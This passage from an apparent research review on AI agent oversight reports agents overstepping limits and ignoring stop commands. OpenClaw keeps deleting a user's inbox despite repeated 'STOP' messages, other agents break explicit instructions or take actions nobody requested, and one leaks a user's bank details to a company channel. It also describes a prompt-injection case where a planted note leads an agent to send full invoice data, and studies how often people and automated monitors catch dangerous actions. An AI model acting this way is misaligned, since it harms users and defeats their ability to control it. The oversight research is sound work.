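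Users also chose which mode to work in. Those who switched to automated review may have been more experienced, had better backups or worked on less sensitive projects, which would exaggerate its advantage. But if they used it for longer jobs, each session gave the agent more chances to do damage, and the true advantage would be larger than it looks.

The user in a manual session may not have reviewed the harmful action either. A user with a broad allow-rule for Python would never see a prompt for a destructive Python script, whereas automated review does not apply such rules. The comparison is therefore between the two modes as people use them, allow-rules included, which makes it useful for choosing a default but a poor test of careful human review. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

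So the comparison is modest evidence that people can give up prompts without more harm, as long as something else checks the agent. It doesn't cover bypass mode, the closest match to OpenClaw's default.

Most trouble that users notice is much milder. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, some of them from the SWE-chat collection, and found 16,118 moments when a programmer objected to what an agent had done. Of these, 90.5% made extra work for the programmer or reduced their trust, rather than causing irreversible damage. The model that judged severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, so the exact share is doubtful. But if most mistakes are just annoying, people have little everyday reason to keep checking for irreversible damage.

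In command-line sessions, almost half of these episodes involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the user had told them not to. A limit that exists only as an instruction to the model, like the approved senders in the inbox example, is therefore unreliable.

### Motives and people missing from the data

Usage logs record what people clicked but not why, and sometimes the user may not have meant to choose a setting at all. In *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user objected that approving one command had changed the mode for all of them. Cursor confirmed that a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" was ticked by default and that clicking "Run" with it ticked switched the mode, so a log would record that user as having chosen automated review.

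Turn lengths offer rough evidence that people use bypass mode more to save attention than to have an agent work while they are away. If they used it mainly for overnight work, its turns should be long. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but Baumann and colleagues found that nine in ten turns last less than a minute and a half. Unless bypass sessions contain unusually few turns, many of their turns must be short too, with the user probably still at the keyboard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* supports the same explanation. Auto-approve contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files that the paper analyses, and the paper attributes its use to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise face per session.

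These users are nearly all programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check afterwards. They can test code, compare versions and undo changes before anyone else sees them. They can't test an email by sending it, because the recipient would already have it. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct the agent, but those people were also using a programming tool.

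Anthropic's wider data includes tasks that resemble those of a personal agent. In the February study, Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Monitoring email and alerting someone to urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions and that only 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% figure is little reassurance to people whose agents handle their email, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

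Other companies have published much less. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users in the middle band. Someone running several agents at once can't watch them all closely, but Cursor gives no approval rates with these figures. OpenAI's numbers cover its own staff, and GitHub seems to have published no comparable figures for its Copilot agents. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, so probably no one has the logs to publish.

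## Experiments on whether people catch dangerous actions

Usage logs can't measure how well people spot danger, so experimenters plant a bad action and see whether the participant refuses it. The results show roughly how much protection users lose when they turn approval prompts off. In a long coding session, users seem to lose very little. But when people had to answer a few questions in plain language, they stopped more than half of the actions they hadn't asked for.

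### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, and the earlier worked example uses its catch rates. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the text had changed.

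The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that automated review missed, or about 5%. This is well below their overall rate, so those commands may have been hard for people to recognise too. At that lower rate, checking everything by hand on top of automated review would save about 6 cents per session in the worked example, instead of 15.

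Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue. The idea comes from older research on browser warnings and phone permissions. Salerno and colleagues note that this research found people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly.

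Fatigue explains only part of the problem, though. Even early in a session, 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so most of them either weren't reading closely or didn't understand what they read. The measured decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, that group would contain more careless reviewers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in that group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

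Real users might catch more dangerous actions than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a research company's test environment was safe. Real users might also catch fewer, because people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code's logs is compatible with either possibility.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the average is hard to apply to any one person. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a small group of careful people might catch nearly all of them while everyone else catches none. In the second case, a careful user would lose a lot of protection by switching prompts off, even though the average user would lose little.

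The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in the experiment. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its business customers, included a blocked action, but not how many of those actions should have been blocked.

Willison, who has often criticised the security of coding agents, found the study's main conclusion easy to believe despite Anthropic's commercial interest in the result, since asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never likely to make them safe. He was more doubtful about Anthropic's separate claims on prompt injection and wanted independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment, because someone who closely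 reviews a few important changes is in a different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 Americans without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

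Participants used one of three designs. Some approved or denied every action. Others had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it never blocked anything itself. The rest set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

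| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer passes some actions to the user | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. The rules also did not reliably save time, because participants had to spend time setting them.

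Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow", so most rules left the decision until later. When the assistant then asked about overreach actions, these participants approved 66.8% of them, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the group that set rules, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

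Part of the gap in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. Participants who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see those prompts, so the people who did were probably more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants had refused every overreach action that their rules decided without a prompt, their approval rate would have been 54%, still well above 40.3%. The experiment can't show why they approved so much. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the worst risks. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

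Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A rule never to spend money would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked nothing useful, because every action it covered in the simulation was overreach. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" while only ten chose "never".

Some of the approved overreach was probably welcome. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is hard to count as a failure of supervision. Before the simulation, participants had said what an assistant should do automatically, only after asking, or never. People in the rules group later approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that they had said it should never take, which is a better sign of lapses. They may have changed their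 minds for good reasons, or they may have just clicked "allow".

These results give reason to doubt that standing limits, which many users say they want, will work well. A limit protects people only if it determines whether an action is allowed before the agent acts, and most of Yan's participants wouldn't commit to a choice between broad categories. Narrower rules might work better, such as allowing messages to a roommate but requiring approval for messages to new recipients. Yan suggests letting the system propose such rules after repeated approvals, though a tired user's approvals would be a poor basis for them.

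### Why one group caught 60% and the other 14%

Bad actions were much more common in Yan's simulation than in Anthropic's test, making up seven of the 18 actions. A participant who approved every action would see a bad one every two or three prompts and soon learn that they were expected to refuse some. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session, sometimes after more than 50 other prompts.

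Another difference is that Yan's participants only had to supervise, whereas the prompts interrupted the testers while they were trying to finish coding tasks. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Yan's questions were also easier to understand. Anyone can form an opinion about a request to read their recent bank transactions, but a shell command may mean little even to someone who reads it slowly. The testers presumably knew more about software than Yan's participants, so a lack of expertise can't explain why they caught less. The kind of bad action differed too, since a user can refuse a lounge pass simply because they don't want one, but has to recognise the danger in a command to block it for being dangerous.

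The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Dangerous actions are probably about as rare in real use as in Anthropic's experiment, so 60% seems too optimistic for everyday supervision. But a personal agent that asks only before it sends a message or spends money would be closer to Yan's experiment in the number and wording of its prompts. Its owner might lose much more by switching them off than a programmer would.

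### How often an agent should ask

These experiments support prompting people less often, but they don't show that people become vigilant once the harmless prompts are gone. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous actions even when fresh. In Yan's study, the automated reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. People who had the reviewer blocked slightly less overreach than those who answered all 18 prompts, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Yan's entire study took participants only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to build up. The safest conclusion is that removing harmless prompts saves attention with little loss of safety.

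The timing of a question also affects how useful it is. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that works in steps, where one mistake spoils every step after it. If each step goes right with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps all go right is *p*ⁿ. The paper's shopping task had eight steps and a *p* of 0.875, so only about 34% of runs would end correctly. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *m* is *p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*).

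When users find a mistake, they start from the last step they approved, look for the first wrong step and correct it. The agent then redoes everything from that point. For each possible set of checkpoints, the model adds the time spent checking to the expected time spent searching and redoing, and picks the set with the lowest total. Suppose the agent gets the first of the eight shopping steps wrong and each step takes 20 seconds to redo. A user who checks only at the end waits 160 seconds for the agent to redo the work, compared with 40 seconds if there was a checkpoint after the second step. If the mistake comes at the last step, redoing it takes 20 seconds either way, so the earlier checks save no time.

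Zhou and colleagues tested these checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The average time was 229 seconds with the checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a 13.5% reduction. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work.

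Nobody in the experiment had to approve every action, so the result isn't evidence that people like approval prompts. One participant in an earlier round of interviews said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Six of the seven runs each person supervised contained a mistake, so checkpoints were unusually likely to be useful. The same model would schedule fewer checkpoints for a more reliable agent.

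The experiment suggests that people welcome an interruption when it saves them work, which may be part of why Claude Code users reject plans much more readily than commands. But saving time and preventing harm can require different checkpoints. In the model, the agent can redo a bad step, but nobody can take back an email that has already reached the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

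### What an approval prompt should show

An approval prompt can appear at the right moment and still leave out what the user needs to know. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users saw approval prompts that didn't make the command's effect clear. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, where the danger comes from what the agent did several steps earlier.

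In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the approval prompt that the agent is about to send more than the totals.

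Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four versions of the approval prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
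| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons stated that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from simply providing the facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the experiment was too small to tell. The adjusted result for the last version was 7.9 percentage points better than for the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The consequence statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps.

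More informative prompts also take longer to read. At the median times, 50 short prompts would take about 14 minutes, and 50 of the most informative ones would take nearly 28. Few people would put up with that, so detailed explanations are practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval.

These volunteers did worse with short prompts than Yan's participants, approving more than half of the malicious requests even though every second request was malicious. So seeing malicious requests often isn't enough to make people good reviewers, at least when the requests look harmless. Hossain and colleagues think habituation would become the main risk in ordinary use, where violations are rare, and call for experiments that vary how often violations occur.

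They also tested the software behind the consequence statement as an automatic barrier, with no human reviewer. With the barrier, one agent carried out a forbidden action in six of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The barrier depends on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

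*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned view of an agent's steps. With it, users decided somewhat faster and felt more confident, but were no better at telling correct results from incorrect ones. Their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer. Displays that summarise an agent's work should therefore be tested the same way as prompts, by planting mistakes and checking whether users catch them.

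### Checking the work without prompts

People who turn off prompts can still watch the agent or inspect its work afterwards. But watching is tiring, and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people who oversee an agent operating a screen can focus too narrowly and miss other problems. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed attacks in which an agent acted against its user, and that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

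People catch more when they inspect finished work, at least when the work is code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

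Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A user who skips prompts to save time may therefore have to spend some of that time inspecting the agent's work to catch even ordinary errors.

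A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and participants overall did about equally well before and after seeing a failure, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, people with reliable agents will rarely be on guard when the agent makes a serious mistake.

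## Workplaces: slow approval, bans and unapproved use

A person who misses most dangerous actions may still go years without a disaster. An employer can't expect the same, because its employees take that small risk thousands of times. At the rate assumed in the earlier worked example, an employee who ran one session every working day would encounter a dangerous action about every four years, while a company with 5,000 such employees would encounter five a day. An agent can therefore reasonably look harmless to the person using it and alarming to the security team.

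Most employers have approved agents slowly or banned the loosely supervised ones, and many employees use unapproved AI anyway. If they do this because they have no approved alternative, unapproved use should fall once they get one. Some evidence supports this for chatbots, but hardly any does for agents.

### What an employer has to settle

Suppose a sales manager wants OpenClaw to handle her work inbox. Her employer has to decide whether the agent will log in as her or use its own account. If it logs in as her, nobody can easily tell which emails she wrote herself. If it has its own account, its actions appear under its own name, and an administrator can shut it off without locking her out. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that only 34% of surveyed executives said their organisation always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to human staff.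 Okta, which sells software for managing logins, commissioned the survey in March.

The employer also has to limit what the agent can reach, but employees can connect one without help from IT. ClawBeat lists several routes, including consent screens for cloud services, passwords saved in a browser the agent controls, and access keys meant for software. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that most Microsoft 365 setups let employees click "Allow" when a new app requests permission to read their mail and open their files.

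An agent with read-only access to data can still leak it if the agent can post elsewhere. Heaton describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave a personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". It posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. The agent could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. Companies have more to fear from the reverse mistake, where an agent posts customer records in an employee's private chat.

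After a mistake like this, the employer needs records to work out what happened. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) explains why a personal agent makes this hard. If the sales manager's agent sends an email from her work account, the company has the email, but her instructions and the agent's drafts, memory and approval log are in her own account with the AI provider. In a lawsuit, a company must hand over documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and it's uncertain whether that includes the records in her account.

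Approval prompts also create a record of who authorised what, a benefit that the experiments on catching bad actions didn't measure. Each entry in the approval log shows what the agent told the user, what she authorised and when. Even if she approved a bad email without reading the prompt, the entry helps establish who authorised it. An employer may therefore want prompts for legal reasons even if its staff are poor at reviewing them.

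Another worry is losing legal privilege. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that privilege didn't protect 31 documents a defendant had generated with a consumer AI tool. The judge also held that the defendant had waived privilege over his lawyers' advice by entering it into the tool. The ruling relied partly on the tool's consumer terms, so a court might treat an enterprise deployment with stricter terms differently. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, courts haven't yet tested whether privilege survives when a personal agent reads a lawyer's email while sorting an inbox.

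The employer must also know who pays if the agent does harm. Armstrong notes in *Openclaw just showed how fast your workforce can outrun your controls* that OpenClaw comes with no indemnity (a supplier's promise to cover a customer's losses). A company that allows OpenClaw probably has nobody to recover its losses from.

### Why slow approval can make sense

An employee who connects an agent to client files puts other people's data at risk. Guy Pistone, chief executive of the technology company Valere, made this argument in Libero's *Perché Meta vuole bandire OpenClaw*, an Italian news report. He said OpenClaw on a developer's machine could reach Valere's cloud services and its clients' sensitive information, including credit card details. The clients never agreed to that risk. If their data leaked, Valere would have to answer to them, and perhaps to regulators, while the developer would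 be unlikely to pay for the damage.

Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites an IBM estimate that data breaches caused by unapproved AI cost $670,000 more on average than those caused by approved AI. Companies with a lot of unapproved AI may have weaker security in general, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

The company may also see less of the benefit than the employee does. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit. Both figures are respondents' opinions, and people notice an hour they saved more easily than a change in company accounts. Still, a manager who can't find the benefit in the accounts has little reason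 to speed up approval.

Waiting also gives a company time to learn from other people's mistakes. But OpenClaw has several releases a week, so a security team that spends two months reviewing it will approve a version that is already out of date.

Large companies are adopting agents faster than small ones. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This suggests that potential losses may not be the main obstacle, because large companies have more to lose. But large companies can also afford the lawyers and security staff who make an agent safe enough to approve.

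The 40% includes companies that are scaling agents in only one department. Across companies of all sizes, about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling agents throughout the business, compared with 47% for chatbots. About one in ten said costs had limited their use of agents, so security isn't the only obstacle.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Deloitte found only one company in five had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte and McKinsey surveyed different companies, but their figures suggest that some large employers are expanding their use of agents before working out how to supervise them.

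### Company bans

Several technology companies banned OpenClaw in February 2026, shortly after it became popular. Libero reports that a Meta executive told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The executive considered the program unpredictable and a threat to privacy. Valere and the start-up Massive banned it too. Other companies allowed only approved programs on work computers, which kept out OpenClaw.

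Meta had tried and failed to acquire OpenClaw, whose creator then joined OpenAI. Libero suggests that this rivalry also gave Meta a commercial reason to keep the program out. Seven months later Meta released Muse, its own personal agent.

But employers had good security reasons for a ban. The exposed control panels that Krebs on Security (2026) reported are more serious when the agent can reach an employer's systems. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions flaws that let attackers bypass login checks and plant malicious text in the program's logs, which makes those logs poor evidence for an audit.

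Bans seem to have become the norm. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), published by the OpenClaw Foundation on 29 September, says that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Organisations had told the foundation that they first needed a stronger common standard for security, safety and governance. Lin gives no figures and had a reason to emphasise the problem, since he was announcing a version of OpenClaw designed to solve it, but the admission is still notable because it comes from the program's own foundation.

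A company can ban OpenClaw and still run hundreds of agents whose access and logs it controls, so a ban is consistent with McKinsey's 40% figure. These employers accept agents, including some that act without asking permission, but object to agents that only the employee who installed them can supervise.

### China's warnings and security guidelines

In March 2026, China warned banks as well as government agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to Banker.bg's *Пекин предупреждава банки и агенции да не използват OpenClaw AI* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Some employees couldn't use the program even on their own phones while connected to the office network. But one agency discouraged staff from installing it without banning it outright, according to an employee who spoke to Reuters and is cited in Futurism's *China Alarmed by Spread of OpenClaw Agents*.

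The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, which it had developed with agent providers and security firms. According to Tom's Hardware, they include these instructions:

| Users should | Users should not |
|---|---|
| Run only the latest official version | Install copies from third-party mirror sites |
| Expose the agent to the internet as little as possible | Use administrator accounts during deployment |
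| Grant the minimum permissions | Install skill packs that require passwords |
| Guard against browser hijacking | Switch off log auditing |

Most of these are standing limits or ways to preserve a record, and none is an approval prompt. A user could follow all eight and still let the agent work overnight. But the database also includes a warning that connecting OpenClaw to messaging apps could give it excessive power to read, change and delete files. People like messaging the agent from their phones, and they would lose that if they heeded the warning.

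The central bank separately called for "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" management of AI in finance. A state research academy planned to start testing standards for trustworthy agents in late March. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was still outpacing regulators, even though they usually respond extremely quickly to new technology.

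### How common is unapproved use?

Survey figures for shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use for work without their employer's approval, vary widely. Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*, a machine-written summary, covers a survey by 1Password, which sells a password manager. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes one by the computer maker Lenovo. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers another by BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft. Journal of Accountancy reports the highest figure, from Cybernews, and Deloitte has a figure from its own 2025 research.

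| Survey | Who answered | Unapproved use |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | 27% |
| Lenovo, 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees at large organisations | 20% to 33% |
| Deloitte, 2025 | Employees | 43% |
| BlackFog, January 2026 | 2,000 employees at American and British companies with over 500 staff | 49% |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries, all recent AI users | 52% |
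| Cybernews | More than 1,000 American employees | 59% |

The estimates differ partly because of how the questions were worded. Okta asked whether people had ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security, so a single use counts. Only 24% said they did it regularly, which is close to 1Password's figure and within Lenovo's range. Perhaps a quarter to a third of office workers use unapproved AI regularly, and about half have used it at least once. BlackFog's 49% doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it seems to describe current use.

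The samples also differ. Okta surveyed only people who had worked with AI in the previous three months. If two-thirds of a company's staff used AI, 52% of them would be about 35% of all staff. Surveys of Americans should also produce higher numbers, because 67% of American workers in Okta's survey had used unapproved AI, compared with 32% in Germany and 31% in France. The French group probably had only about 50 people, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but the gap with the United States is too wide to be chance.

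Unapproved use isn't always forbidden. In the Cybernews survey, only 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI. Of those who used it, 57% said their direct manager knew and supported them.

Okta, BlackFog and 1Password all sell products that a worried employer might buy, so they have an incentive to define shadow AI broadly and publicise the biggest number. But 1Password published one of the lowest figures, so commercial interest can't explain the whole spread. No academic or official survey seems to measure unapproved use in a comparable way.

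### Why employees go around IT

Okta's respondents, who could evidently choose more than one reason, mostly gave convenience as their reason for using unapproved tools. Of these respondents, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. A further reason, given by 57%, was a slow or difficult approval process, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% hadn't known they needed approval.

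These answers partly support the idea that people use unapproved tools because they have no good approved alternative. So does BlackFog's finding that 63% of employees consider it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provides no approved option. But convenience and habit were more common reasons, and even an excellent approved tool might be harder to use than an account the employee already has. The reasons Okta reports don't include a wish to escape monitoring, though few people would admit to that.

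BlackFog also found 60% thought unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Senior people were the most tolerant. Among presidents and top executives, 69% believed speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used shadow AI.

Executives seem the most willing to take these risks, even though they have the most to lose if the company suffers. This complicates the economic argument that employees take the risks because the company bears the losses. Executives may be under more pressure to deliver, or less afraid of being punished for breaking rules.

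In Lenovo's survey, 70% of employees also said stricter policies on how staff can use AI would reassure them. Their answers didn't commit them to following such policies, and they may have been thinking of their colleagues' behaviour rather than their own. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of oversight.

### From unapproved chatbots to unapproved agents

Most of this evidence is about AI tools in general, and chatbots are the ones companies use most widely. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot discloses one document, but an agent connected to her mailbox can keep reading new messages for months and may be able to send or delete email.

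Okta reports that 68% of workers use AI agents, but the survey's examples of agents include Microsoft Copilot, Zendesk AI and Salesforce Einstein. Employers often supply these products, and some people use them mainly to ask questions. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many workers use unapproved agents that act on their own.

No public survey seems to count how many employees let an agent like OpenClaw act on their work accounts. BlackFog's survey comes closer. It found that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT's approval or oversight, but that may include people who only linked a note-taking app to a work calendar. The 51% is slightly more than the 49% who used unapproved tools, so if everyone answered consistently, at least a few employees connected an approved tool in an unapproved way.

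Laptop bans do little to stop agents that run in the cloud. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* describes the problem Meta's Muse creates for companies whose staff keep work information on their own phones. Dominik Angerer, chief executive of the software company Storyblok, suggests supplying company phones or routing personal ones through a private network. Arnold & Porter explains that a separate device may no longer be enough, because a cloud agent reaches information through accounts and an employee can connect it to her work email from any device. To stop this, an administrator would have to block the agent's connection to the account.

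Many of these newer agents ask their users for permission. Claude Duet, a personal agent that Anthropic launched in October, requests approval before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes information. An employee could reasonably feel that she is supervising it well, but her employer can't set its limits, read its log or switch it off, so the company barely supervises it.

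### Does an approved tool reduce unapproved use?

The security company Netskope has the best before-and-after evidence, though it covers generative AI apps rather than agents. The share of AI users who used personal accounts at work fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to at least 60%. Netskope's report used security data from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). Because the figures are based on observed behavior, they don't depend on employees admitting to unapproved use.

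BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* points out that the 47% includes people who used a personal account alongside an approved tool, so the two groups overlap. If every AI user had at least one of the two kinds of account, the share relying only on personal accounts fell from 75% to at most 40%, while the share using both rose from 3% to at least 7%. Approved accounts seem to have replaced many personal ones, though some people kept theirs.

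Over roughly the same period, the share of workers with access to approved tools rose from under 40% to around 60%, according to Deloitte findings reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Enterprise AI Scales Fast, but Structural Change Lags, Study Finds*. The timing fits the idea that employees switch when they get an approved alternative.

Employers were also blocking apps, so the approved tools may not have caused the fall in personal account use. Nine in ten organisations in Netskope's data blocked at least one app, and some employees may have given up a personal account only because it stopped working. Netskope's customers pay for monitoring, so they may manage AI more actively than other companies. Incidents in which employees broke data rules while using AI more than doubled in a year, so the move to managed accounts didn't make all AI use safe.

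No comparable evidence seems to exist for agents. A good test would give some teams an approved agent that can reach the same accounts as OpenClaw, give others only a chatbot, and measure unapproved connections in both groups before and after.

The quality of the approved tool probably matters a great deal. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. An employee who wants her inbox sorted overnight gains little from a chatbot that can't open it, however quickly IT provides one.

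## Incident reports and who bore the harm

Some of the harms employers fear have already happened to people who ran agents for themselves. The best-documented incident reports show which check was missing and who was harmed, though such reports can't show how common the harm is. In two of the three best-known cases from 2026, the user expected the agent to ask before acting.

### A deleted inbox

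Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox before trying it on her real one in February 2026. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more text. Yue says compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting mail. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the agent kept going, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds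 of emails.

Yue was the only person who could have stopped the agent, and she was watching it and trying to. PC Gamer quotes someone who replied to her post and claimed that the word "stop" on its own would have worked. If so, the emergency stop depended on exact wording, which is a poor design for someone who is panicking.

Yue bore nearly all of the harm. It may have been temporary, because one of the agent's commands was labelled as moving old mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days. PC Gamer wondered whether the episode was real, since the evidence is Yue's own screenshots, but she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her professionally.

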